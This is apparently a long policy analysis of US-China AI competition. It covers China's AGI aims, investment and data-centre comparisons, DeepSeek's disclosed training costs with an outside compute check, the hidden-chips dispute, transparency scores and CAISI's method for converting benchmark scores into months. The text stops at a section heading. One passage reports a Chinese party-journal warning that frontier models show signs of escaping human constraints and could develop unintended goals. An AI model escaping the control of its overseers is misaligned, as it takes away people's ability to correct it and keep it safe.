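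China set itself the goal of leading the world in AI five years before the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips, so neither those controls nor the Action Plan can have caused it to set that goal. The main effect of American restrictions was to speed up China's existing effort on chips. Kyle Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told a congressional committee that China had wanted a leading chip industry since at least 2014, but that two rounds of American restrictions "kicked China's semiconductor efforts into high gear".

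The current five-year plan, for 2026 to 2030, combines the two earlier approaches. The German Marshall Fund's *China’s Next Technology Push* finds that it puts broad use of AI ahead of an exclusive focus on the frontier. But the plan also calls for China to seek "a dominant position of technological development" and adopt "unconventional measures" for breakthroughs in chips, machine tools and other weak points, according to Euclera's English translation, *15th Five-Year Plan*. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) quotes the researcher Meicen Sun, who recalls that five years earlier Chinese science officials mostly hoped not to fall too far behind the United States.

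Unlike AI Plus, the five-year plan calls for "exploring development paths" for *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which many translators render as artificial general intelligence. The consultancy Trivium China, in *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026), calls it the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. One reader of a LessWrong post, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, pointed out that the Chinese words can also mean "general-purpose AI", a system useful for many things but not necessarily able to match people at most of them. Another answered that even a short phrase in a five-year plan matters, because these plans set the priorities by which the party judges officials.

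The phrase is ambiguous, and it takes up less than half a sentence in a document of about 140 pages. The plan also calls for a "brain-inspired general intelligence system", but as one item in a list of brain research tasks, after new treatments for brain disease. The plan does not describe a crash programme for AGI, though Beijing may still have one.

### The case that China is running different races

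Chan has made the best-known argument that China is not sprinting to AGI, first in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* and then at greater length in the testimony. Chan argues that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a general-purpose technology to make many industries more productive, and that Chinese developers compete mainly on efficiency, adoption and use in the physical world.

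Chinese developers favour efficient designs that run only part of a model for each word, and they store a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Many publish open-weight models, and people have downloaded Chinese models more often than American ones on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. China also has the suppliers of batteries, sensors and motors that robots need. The robot maker Unitree said it built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

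In a Brookings podcast, *Are the US and China really in an AI ‘race’?* (2026), Chan summed this up by calling China "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AI will transform the economy but not that everything depends on reaching AGI. R. David Edelman, a former White House official, said in the same episode that American companies focus on benchmarks while China is putting AI into factories.

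A government could reasonably choose this course if it expected to lose little by coming second. The Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* quotes the writer Dan Wang, who expects Chinese developers to follow closely if an American company reaches superintelligence, much as the Soviet Union soon followed the United States to the atomic bomb. A government that shared his view could put its effort into using the technology well. That would be a terrible mistake if a lead of a few months turned out to be decisive, but Beijing may not believe that it would.

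Spreading AI through the economy can still be a way of competing. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, argues that cheap open models help Chinese factories and logistics companies adopt AI, and that Chinese manufacturing also strengthens Chinese AI. An article in *American Affairs* treats it as beyond dispute that Beijing wants international leadership in AI, but argues that Beijing measures success differently.

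Asked on the podcast whether "race" was the right word, Chan said it oversimplifies, but a month later, in *Why Washington fears China's open source AI*, he described a race between the two countries over "global power and influence". These statements are compatible if he objects only to the idea of a single race to AGI. But his argument is much more useful for judging whether China is racing to AGI than whether it wants to be ahead of the US. China can want to lead in robots and in the number of countries that run its models without racing to AGI.

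### The case that China is aiming for AGI

Some of China's most important companies do say they are aiming for AGI; Chan's testimony mentions DeepSeek and Alibaba. At a company conference in September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI only a starting point and superintelligence the ultimate goal. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that, more recently, the developer Zhipu has said it wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement, the process the American dominance doctrine relies on, "a very plain idea".

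Such remarks are good evidence of what the companies hope to do, although founders may exaggerate to attract investors and researchers. They are much weaker evidence of what the Chinese government wants, since American companies spoke of AGI for years while most of the US government ignored them.

The Chinese state does fund the industry, however. ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* describes how government guidance funds, which steer public money into favoured industries, have spread to more kinds of AI company, with state investors leading some of the largest funding rounds. Chan's testimony mentions a new $138 billion national venture fund that has robots and other "embodied AI" as a key target. This funding shows that Beijing cares a great deal about AI, but investing in robots fits the diffusion account at least as well as the AGI account, and chips are useful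 for both.

Beijing also treats its AI researchers as a strategic asset. In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. The authorities feared that travellers might give away secrets or that the United States might detain them as bargaining chips. A government could have those fears about any valuable industry, but the advice suggests that Beijing sees AI as more than just another consumer technology.

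In November 2026, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published a warning about superintelligence that surprised many people outside China. A shorter version on the journal's website, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) ("What practical challenges face the global governance of AI"), says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It adds that in an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop unintended goals and even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, an American specialist in Chinese AI policy cited by jacquesthibs, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

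It weakens one popular argument that China isn't racing, which is that its leaders have never taken the idea of superintelligence seriously. But it neither states an intent to build such a system nor calls for slowing down, and people who take superintelligence seriously may decide either to restrain themselves or to get there first. CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reported that the Chinese foreign ministry said in September that it "respects" Trump's use of the term "super intelligence". By contrast, that remark is probably just politeness.

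### What evidence can show about hidden aims

The absence of AGI from the AI Plus plan is only weak evidence that China is not secretly racing to build it, because a government with a secret AGI programme would be unlikely to announce it in a plan about elder care and farm machinery. Suppose, for illustration, that a Chinese government racing to AGI would leave it out of AI Plus 80% of the time, and that a government with no such aim would leave it out 95% of the time. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should then lower the chance of a secret race only from 50% to about 46%.

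Actions that would be costly for a government with the hidden aim are more informative. AI Plus gains some weight in this way, because it has turned into work for ministries, and officials who spend years on AI in factories and schools are not merely keeping up a pretence. Open-weight models are another example. A country that wanted a lasting monopoly on the most powerful AI would have good reason not to let its rivals download its best models. (The signal is weaker than it looks, though, because a developer that is behind has less to lose by publishing and could stop once it was ahead.)

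Computing power is the hardest part of an AI effort to hide, because training a frontier model takes huge numbers of advanced chips and a lot of electricity, usually in a few places. Satellites can photograph the buildings and power lines but not what the machines inside are running, and a government could quietly take over data centres that companies had built for customers. Outsiders therefore have a fair chance of noticing a very large Chinese effort, but a much worse chance of knowing its purpose.

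### How much each country spends

Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*, from September 2026, gives the most careful comparison of Chinese and US investment. Rhodium expects Chinese companies to spend 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) on AI infrastructure in 2026, about twice as much as in 2025. It puts data-centre investment in the United States at about $800 billion. Rhodium surveyed 13 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and the three big state telecoms firms. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is not among them, but its plans appear to be in the total, since Rhodium names it as the largest contributor to the 2026 increase.

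Goldman Sachs counts fewer companies in figures that Wallstreetcn published in *AI大战* ("The AI war"). It puts 2026 capital spending at more than $750 billion for Amazon, Meta, Google, Microsoft and Oracle combined, and at $100 billion for Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu. Both totals include capital spending on things other than AI.

The gap in private investment is even wider. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) reports $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China in 2025. But these figures exclude state money, which is where China differs most.

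Spending in dollars also exaggerates the difference in what each country has built. Goldman Sachs says that data centres cost much less to build in China, and that by mid-2025 China had 60% as much data-centre capacity as the United States. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) mapped individual buildings and estimated capacity at the end of 2026 at 56 gigawatts for the United States and more than 24 for China, or about 43% as much. It also found that published estimates for China differ by a factor of 15, so no single figure is very reliable.

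| Source | United States | China | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhodium Group, 2026 | about $800 billion | $139 billion | US data-centre investment; AI infrastructure spending by large Chinese companies |
| Goldman Sachs, in Wallstreetcn, 2026 | over $750 billion | $100 billion | All capital spending by five US and four Chinese companies |
| Stan, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | Private investment only |
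| Everlyn and colleagues, end of 2026 | 56 GW | over 24 GW | Power capacity of data centres |

Capacity is also an imperfect measure because it counts electricity rather than computing power. Data centres with older chips do much less computing per watt, and some data centres do no AI work. China's share of the computing power useful for frontier models is therefore probably well below 43%.

Chinese government spending could add substantially to the company figures. According to Goldman Sachs, the government plans to invest 2 trillion yuan in a national computing network between 2026 and 2030, or roughly $60 billion a year at Rhodium's exchange rate. Adding all of it to Rhodium's total would give about $200 billion, a quarter of the American figure. That is probably too high, because the state telecoms firms in Rhodium's survey are likely to build part of the network, so some of the money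 would be counted twice.

### Different aims or too few chips?

We can't conclude from these totals that China isn't trying to race unless Chinese companies could spend more and chose not to.

Events since 2024 suggest that many Chinese technology companies could not get enough chips to spend more on AI. Rhodium Group reports that Tencent's capital spending drifted down in 2025 because it had difficulty getting AI chips, unlike Alibaba, which can make its own and has more access to data centres abroad. In 2026 Chinese factories delivered more chips, some of Nvidia's became easier to get, and spending began to rise steeply. Companies with modest aims would not have spent so much more once chips became available. Reuters reports in *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026) that Zhipu fell behind schedule with its next big model soon after Washington tightened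 the rules on renting computing power abroad that November.

Money is short as well. Stan quotes DeepSeek's founder as saying "we simply can't afford to train the largest models" and cites Rhodium's finding that revenue from AI labs covers less than 8% of this year's spending. Logan Wright, who co-wrote the Rhodium study, expects finance to matter more than chips in the long run.

Relative to the size of their cloud computing businesses, which rent out computers, the big Chinese companies are investing about as much as the American ones. The investment bank Jefferies found that over the four quarters to the middle of 2026, capital spending equaled 111% of cloud revenue in China and 119% in the United States, according to JRJ's *中国云厂商资本开支转向智能算力* (2026) ("Chinese cloud companies' capital spending shifts to AI computing"). As a share of total sales in the second quarter, the Chinese companies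 spent less, 25% against 33%.

Shortages explain much of the difference in scale, but not all of it, because the Chinese state could choose to relieve some of them. If Beijing believed that the first country to reach AGI would dominate the world, it would be odd for China's most famous AI developer to be short of money while a $138 billion state fund gives priority to robots. Rhodium Group expects even more aggressive state investment to go to chips rather than frontier labs. But a government that did want to race might make the same choice, since extra money is of little use to a lab that cannot buy chips. If Beijing directs domestic chips to one or two labs for enormous training runs once those chips are plentiful, the diffusion account will look much less convincing.

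The shortage may have helped create the strategy. Chan attributes China's emphasis on efficiency and applications partly to a lack of computing power and capital, and partly to government priorities. The Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of China's main AI conference, found that Chinese labs had reorganised to cope with scarcity but still wanted more advanced chips. However, the government favoured applications before the shortage began, and AI Plus resembles its earlier efforts to spread computers and the internet.

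### Chinese views of the race

Xiao Qian, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, accepts that the two countries compete but thinks "race" is a misleading and harmful description. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao gives three reasons. AI development depends on supply chains, researchers and open-source work that cross borders, so one country's gain is not simply the other's loss. A race rewards speed, which makes companies and governments less willing to share information about risks. A race also creates mistrust, which worsens the security dilemma.

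Xiao also warns of a danger specific to AI, which is that when a system fails, a rival may be unable to tell the failure from an attack and may have very little time to decide. Xiao therefore proposes small steps, such as joint exercises about accidents and a way to communicate when one happens. The point about shared supply chains is less persuasive than it used to be, since both governments have been working to become independent of each other.

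Other Chinese critics object more directly to American policy. *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026) ("Working together to build a fair and reasonable system of global AI governance"), a second article on the website of the party journal Qiushi, opposes stretching the idea of national security and placing one country's security above that of others. It does not name the United States, but Beijing usually makes this complaint about export controls. The article also urges governments to stop treating AI as a tool or weapon in their rivalries and to start with less sensitive subjects, such as disaster relief. Xi Jinping put it more gently in July, saying that AI should be a symphony and not one country's solo. Xinhua's *让人工智能不断增进全人类福祉、推动人类文明进步* (2026) repeated the line approvingly.

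In an essay summarised in *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), the scholar Jiang Yuhao argues that huge corporate spending on AI has not made the economy much more efficient outside the technology industry, especially in America, and that calling the technology "Super Intelligence" will not change this.

Beijing has an interest in all these arguments because China is behind in chips and would benefit if the United States stopped restricting them. Competitive language is also common within China. Edelman, on the Brookings podcast, thought the race was more of a pretext for policy in the United States and "more baked into the dynamic in China". Zhou (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* ("From technological change to global governance"), praises China's commitment to AI for the good of all. The essay also describes an escalating contest between models,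 lists the tests on which Chinese models have beaten American ones, and calls electricity supply a new battlefield in the global AI race.

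## DeepSeek: what a Chinese developer disclosed about its training

DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou that grew out of a hedge fund called High-Flyer, became famous outside China in January 2025, when it released the reasoning model R1. A month earlier it had published a detailed account of how it trained V3, the general-purpose model on which R1 is built. The account includes DeepSeek's own figures for chips, hours and cost, most of which outsiders can't verify.

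### What DeepSeek disclosed

V3 is a "mixture of experts" model. Most of its layers contain 256 small sub-networks, called experts. For each token (a word or part of a word), each of these layers uses eight of the 256, plus one more expert that is always on. V3 therefore uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any given token, which makes it much cheaper to train and run than if it used them all.

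The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) also states that DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens of text with a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. It even lists the learning rate at each stage of training. DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. This doubles the speed in theory, but rounding errors can spoil the training. The company explains how it kept those errors small.

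The R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), explains how DeepSeek taught V3 to reason. It first trained a trial version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each question, and for mathematics a simple program checked which were right. Each answer then received a score relative to the rest of its group:

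score = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 are right, each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes answers like the right ones more likely. On a mathematics competition for American high-school students, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English, so DeepSeek built R1 itself in more stages, using about 800,000 selected examples as well as reinforcement learning.

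DeepSeek also described some of its failures. Rewarding the model for each correct step of its reasoning was not worthwhile, and neither was a search method borrowed from game-playing programs. Reinforcement learning on two small models, of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, produced no meaningful improvement. Publishing such failures saves competitors time, and researchers elsewhere soon built on DeepSeek's method, which fits Arbel and Tokson's argument that AI knowledge leaks.

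DeepSeek disclosed R1's cost in a revised version of the R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025. As with V3, DeepSeek calculated the cost by multiplying the number of chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) by an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour.

| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pre-training (learning to predict text) | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
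| V3: post-training (learning to act as an assistant) | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating examples for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **R1 total** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

### What it left out

DeepSeek disclosed very little about its training data. For V3, it wrote that it had raised the share of mathematics and programming and added languages other than English and Chinese, but it named no sources. The revised R1 paper adds that the text came from ordinary web pages and e-books. It also says that some of those pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, which matters in the later dispute over copied outputs. It does not say which books DeepSeek used or how it obtained them.

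The cost tables cover only chip time on the final runs. DeepSeek says that V3's training was so stable that it never had to go back to an earlier version, but this describes only one run, and earlier attempts may have gone worse. The R1 paper mentions reinforcement learning on models of 32 billion and 230 billion parameters, and preparatory experiments on older Nvidia A100 chips, but the $294,000 cost given for R1 includes none of this work. The paper lists DeepSeek's researchers by name but does not give their total pay. DeepSeek has also not disclosed how many chips it owns.

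### Why $5.6 million is the price of one run

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives a cost of $5.6 million for training V3. This is not the full cost of building the model, because it excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (An ablation experiment compares models trained with and without some feature to see whether it helps.) Many people left out this qualification when they repeated the number a month later, and some wrongly gave it as the cost of R1, another DeepSeek model.

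Even the $10,000 figure for V3's post-training is incomplete. DeepSeek trained V3 partly on the outputs of an early R1-series model, and the table does not include the cost of making that model.

Treating the chips as rented also makes the sum look small. If each of the 2,048 chips cost $30,000 (an illustrative price), the cluster cost about $61 million, excluding the building, network and electricity. Only part of that should be charged to V3, since the chips went on to do other work. But a company without a cluster, or without the people who designed V3, could not have produced it for $5.6 million.

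The $5.6 million covers a single training run, so it isn't comparable to the billions that American companies spend on AI in a year, though some commentators compared the two. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, offered a fairer comparison in January 2025, when he wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which DeepSeek had named as one of V3's peers, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Amodei favours tight chip controls and had reasons to play down DeepSeek's achievement, but if his figure is right, V3 was several times cheaper to train than a comparable American model released some months earlier. That is impressive, though prices in AI fall quickly anyway.

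The $5.6 million figure helps in estimating the cost of repeating a known training recipe, but it is close to useless for estimating how much China spends on AI.

### Checking the numbers from outside

Outsiders can test whether DeepSeek's figures fit together. Training compute is roughly six operations for each active parameter and each token. About two of them process the text (a multiplication and an addition), and the other four work out how to adjust the parameter. For V3's pre-training:

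6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The reported 2.664 million chip-hours are about 9.6 billion chip-seconds. Dividing the run's total operations by that number gives about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip. An H800's peak speed is about 990 trillion with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit numbers, so DeepSeek's chips ran at about 35% of the 16-bit peak or 17% of the 8-bit peak. Large training runs often reach only 30 to 50% of the 16-bit peak, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. DeepSeek's figure is therefore ordinary, especially for a run that did most of its arithmetic in 8 bits.

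The check does rule out any claim to have trained V3 for less than about $900,000 at that rent, because the run would have needed about 460,000 chip-hours even at the full 8-bit speed.

Anyone can check DeepSeek's parameter counts, because the company published the weights. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) counts about 11.5 billion parameters in each of the 58 layers with experts and 0.58 billion in each of the three layers without. Adding the two tables that convert between tokens and numbers brings the total to 671 billion, the figure DeepSeek gave. Counting only the nine experts per layer used for each token, instead of all 257, gives about 37 billion active parameters.

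DeepSeek is the only source for its token and chip-hour figures. If it had used twice as many tokens in the same time, its chips would have run at 35% of their 8-bit peak, which is high but possible. If it had used twice as many chip-hours as it reported, they would have run at 17% of their 16-bit peak, which is poor but also possible. A tenfold understatement of the hours is very hard to believe, since it would mean that a team that published some of the best engineering in the field was wasting more than 95% of its hardware's capacity. The arithmetic therefore makes a huge lie unlikely, but it can't rule out a twofold one or a separate run that failed.

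The same rule gives a rough minimum for some of the research that the $5.6 million leaves out. The V3 report describes eight ablation runs, four on a small model and four on a larger one with about 21 billion active parameters. Together they used about 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP, or 11% of V3's pre-training compute. These are only the experiments DeepSeek chose to include in two tables, and the real total was probably much larger.

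### The dispute over hidden chips

Soon after R1 came out, Alexandr Wang, then head of the American data company Scale AI, said on television that DeepSeek had about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and could not talk about them because of US export controls. He gave no evidence. The research firm SemiAnalysis then also estimated about 50,000 chips, but its figure covered Nvidia's whole Hopper generation: H100s, H800s and the weaker H20s. It estimated that DeepSeek's servers cost well over a billion dollars.

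The two claims have different legal implications. The United States had banned sales of the H100 to China since 2022, but Nvidia designed the H800 and then the H20 to comply with the export rules at the time. A large stock made up mostly of those two chips could therefore be entirely legal. Nvidia has said that DeepSeek used lawfully acquired H800s.

*The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) describes a report by the House Select Committee on China that accused Nvidia of designing chips "while skirting US export controls" and asked whether restricted chips were reaching China through Singapore. The report only raised the Singapore route as a question, and no public evidence shows that DeepSeek trained V3 on smuggled hardware.

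The compute check can't show whether DeepSeek used H800s or H100s, because both chips do arithmetic equally fast. They differ in the links through which chips in the same server exchange data, which Nvidia slowed on the H800. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives a link speed of 160 gigabytes per second, which fits an H800 and is far below what an H100 can do. DeepSeek also avoided tensor parallelism, a common way of dividing the work that relies heavily on those links. A company with plenty of H100s would have had much less reason to avoid it. DeepSeek probably trained V3 on H800s, whatever other chips it owns.

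Owning 50,000 chips is also consistent with training V3 on 2,048 of them. The run lasted about 54 days and would have used 4% of that stock, leaving the rest for research and for serving users. The best reading is probably that SemiAnalysis was roughly right, and that DeepSeek told the truth about V3 but left most of its computing power out of what it published. However, the SemiAnalysis estimate depends on industry sources that nobody else can check.

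### V4 and Kimi K3

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) again describes the design of the company's next big release at length. The larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. DeepSeek even estimates that the model is 3 to 6 months behind the frontier on reasoning.

The rule of six gives about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute for V4-Pro, three times as much as for V3. Compute therefore doubled each year over roughly a year and a half, about as fast as Rhodium Group expects Chinese spending on AI infrastructure to grow in 2026. This growth is fast, but it does not look like a crash programme.

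But nobody can take the check further. The V3 report had a table of chip-hours and dollars in its introduction and a section on its computing cluster, but V4's introduction gives no such figures and its table of contents lists no section on the cluster. A report on a newer small model, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), describes its data only as more diverse and multimodal (not just text), and compares the model with its predecessors on DeepSeek's internal tests.

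Moonshot AI, a Chinese rival of DeepSeek, took a similar approach. It announced K3 in July 2026 as the first open model with 2.8 trillion parameters (*Kimi K3*, 2026) and released the weights later that month. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports, from the configuration file alone, that K3 has 93 layers and uses 16 of its 896 experts at a time. Moonshot's 47-page technical report puts the active parameters at 104 billion, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*.

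Before that figure was available, *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* estimated 50 billion. The estimate was off by a factor of two, even though it was made with access to the model and knowledge of its total size and number of experts. Guesses about closed American models are based on less information.

Nvidia's developer page for K3 lists both the amount of training text and the method of collecting it as "Undisclosed". Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, however, says that Moonshot did explain how it collected the data, but did not release any. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that Moonshot trained K3's predecessor, K2, on 15.5 trillion tokens. If K3 used as much text as K2, its pre-training took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If it used as much as V4-Pro, its pre-training took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

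So both companies became less open about the inputs to training as their models improved. They may be hiding useful information from competitors, including each other. They may also have learned from the events of 2025 that disclosing how many Nvidia chips they use invites an American investigation. Either way, officials in Washington now have to rely more on estimates of how much computing power Chinese developers use, and relying on estimates is also what led to the missile gap.

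### Are American developers more open?

The best comparison across countries is Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on 100 indicators. The December 2025 edition was the first to include Chinese companies. AIGazine's *IBM Hits 95 on AI Transparency Index While Industry Average Drops* lists the scores. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) shows which companies submitted their own reports and which left the reporting to the Index's researchers.

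| Company | Country | Score | Report prepared by |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | United States | 95 | IBM |
| Anthropic | United States | 46 | Index researchers |
| Google | United States | 41 | Google |
| Amazon | United States | 39 | Amazon |
| OpenAI | United States | 35 | OpenAI |
| DeepSeek | China | 32 | Index researchers |
| Meta | United States | 31 | Meta |
| Alibaba | China | 26 | Index researchers |

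Nationality explains little of the variation in these scores. The two Chinese companies are near the bottom of the list, but DeepSeek and OpenAI are only three points apart, while IBM and Meta, both American, are 64 points apart. DeepSeek might also have scored higher if it had submitted its own report, as OpenAI did.

A single score doesn't show how much companies differ in what they keep secret. In a table in *DeepSeek-R1* comparing R1 with American models, DeepSeek listed the architecture and number of parameters for its own models but had to leave those cells blank for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and o1. OpenAI stopped disclosing such details with GPT-4 in 2023. A Chinese official would therefore have less information for estimating OpenAI's training compute than an American official would have for estimating V3's. This difference matters because the security dilemma depends on what each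 side believes about the other.

By contrast, almost all developers are secretive about data and computing power. Stanford University (2025) calls the whole industry "systemically opaque" about training data, training compute, how people use the models and what effects they have. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* warns that publishing a model's weights does not guarantee transparency. It lists DeepSeek and Alibaba, along with OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Anthropic, among ten companies that disclose no key information about their environmental impact, including energy use. Energy figures would have given outsiders a second way to check claims about compute.

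The hardest thing to learn about Chinese AI companies is their relationship with the state. DeepSeek rarely speaks publicly. Thorbecke (2025), in *DeepSeek Is Warning of a Jobpocalypse*, noted that its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, had last appeared in public nine months earlier, at a meeting with Xi Jinping. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) records American allegations that leading Chinese firms have military ties, which Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai (the developer Zhipu) deny. It also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have dropped their bans on military use and now seek defence partnerships. American companies' work for the armed forces is at least partly public, while for Chinese companies there is often only an accusation and a denial. This gap matters more for the arms test than the missing chip-hours do, because technical figures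 such as parameter counts don't show whether a model has military customers.

### The "Sputnik moment"

On 27 January 2025, a week after R1's release, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value as investors feared that efficient models would need fewer chips. Liu and Widder quote Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, telling the Senate that people were calling R1 the "Sputnik moment" for AI. Brown recounts in *China’s DeepSeek illustrates how AI is shaping our political norms* that President Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" and that the Australian government identified DeepSeek as a threat to national security.

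Some writers urged caution at once. *DeepSeek's AI* (Petersen, 2025) asked readers to examine the language of the news stories as well as the claims about the breakthrough. *DeepSeek as a Power Object* (Breunig, 2025) borrowed the scholar Donna Haraway's term for something that people know is important but do not fully understand, and onto which they project their own concerns. The $5.6 million figure supports this view, because DeepSeek had published it a month before the panic and had stated beside it which costs it excluded.

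Liu and Widder tested the idea more systematically. They compared how four groups discussed DeepSeek in the months after the release: the US government, Chinese state media, users of the American forum Reddit, and users of Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. US officials saw Nvidia's chip as a chokepoint that was leaking. The state news agency Xinhua saw the same chip as evidence that a blockade had failed, and celebrated R1 as having come out of nowhere. Reddit users talked about Nvidia's share price. On Zhihu, engineers who cheered for DeepSeek pointed out that it still depended on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips.

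Liu and Widder argue that talk of a race reinforces itself. Officials use it to justify spending and restrictions, which people then cite as proof of the race. After R1, for example, American officials argued that efficient Chinese models made it more urgent to build enormous data centres faster, though they could have concluded that such centres were less necessary. This is evidence that the competition meets the reaction test, at least on the American side, and it resembles the way a mistaken belief can start a race.

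But Liu and Widder go too far when they write that the race is not a fact the commentary describes. People also disagreed about the Anglo-German naval race while it was going on. Different interpretations of a chip show that the chip alone does not prove a race. The users of two websites are also not a fair sample of either country's public.

The comparison with Sputnik is also weak. An intercontinental missile launched Sputnik, so Americans had good reason for military alarm. R1 was a free download that American companies could run and study the day it appeared. It showed that a Chinese company could come close to the frontier, but not that China was building weapons.

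Both governments also conclude more from the chip than the record supports. If DeepSeek bought its H800s while they were legal, V3 is not evidence that chips evaded export controls. It is also poor evidence that a blockade failed, because DeepSeek trained V3 on chips that the original American rules allowed.

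## Kimi K3 and the US government's tests of Chinese models

Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so the US government can download and test them instead of relying on the developers' claims about their capabilities. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the unit of the US standards agency NIST that tests AI models, has published results from such tests since September 2025, on instructions in the AI Action Plan. The US government therefore knows far more about released Chinese models than it knew about Soviet missiles in 1958.

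People still disagree widely about the size of the capability gap. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. In *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, Shen (2026) reported that analysts thought it could narrow the gap with the United States within "weeks". A week after the release, CAISI and its British counterpart reported that K3 was well behind the best American models at cyberattacks.

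### How CAISI turns test scores into months

CAISI tests each model on a set of benchmarks, which are standard collections of tasks. Percentages from different benchmarks are hard to combine because a five-point lead doesn't mean the same thing on an easy test as on a hard one. CAISI therefore uses item response theory, a method from psychology for comparing students who have answered exam questions of different difficulty, and treats the models as students and the tasks as questions.

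Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The probability p that the model solves the task is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves that task half the time. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties together, choosing the values that best fit all its results, which in 2026 covered 35 models.

CAISI reports models' ability on a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players, on which a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of success. The odds are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing, or p/(1 − p). On this scale, the ratio between two models' odds is the same on every task.

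Suppose a model solves 75% of a set of equally difficult tasks. Its odds of solving each task are 0.75/0.25 = 3. A model 400 points lower has a tenth of those odds, 0.3, so it solves 0.3/1.3, or about 23%. On a much easier set, where the stronger model solves 99%, its odds are 99, so the weaker model's odds are 9.9 and it solves about 91%. The same difference in ability produces a gap of 52 percentage points on the first set and 8 on the second.

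To convert a gap in points into months, CAISI plots each model's score against its release date. It draws a straight line through the American frontier models, starting with OpenAI's o1, and another through the Chinese ones. A model counts as frontier only if it scored higher than every earlier model from its country. The capability gap is the horizontal distance between the lines. CAISI also offers a simpler comparison: it names the American model that a Chinese model most resembles and says when it came out.

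DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points in the spring of 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That 460-point difference means GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds of solving a given task. CAISI (2026) judged V4 Pro similar to GPT-5, which was released about eight months earlier. If GPT-5 also scores about 800, the American frontier rose by nearly 60 points a month over that period. At that rate, CAISI's margin of error for V4 Pro (±28 points) equals only about half a month of progress. The choice of tests matters much more than this statistical error.

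The conversion from points to months also depends on how fast American models improve. If they had gained 115 points a month, the same 460-point gap would have counted as four months. The gap in months may therefore shrink because American progress has sped up, even if Chinese models have come no closer in ability.

### From DeepSeek V3.1 to GLM-5.2

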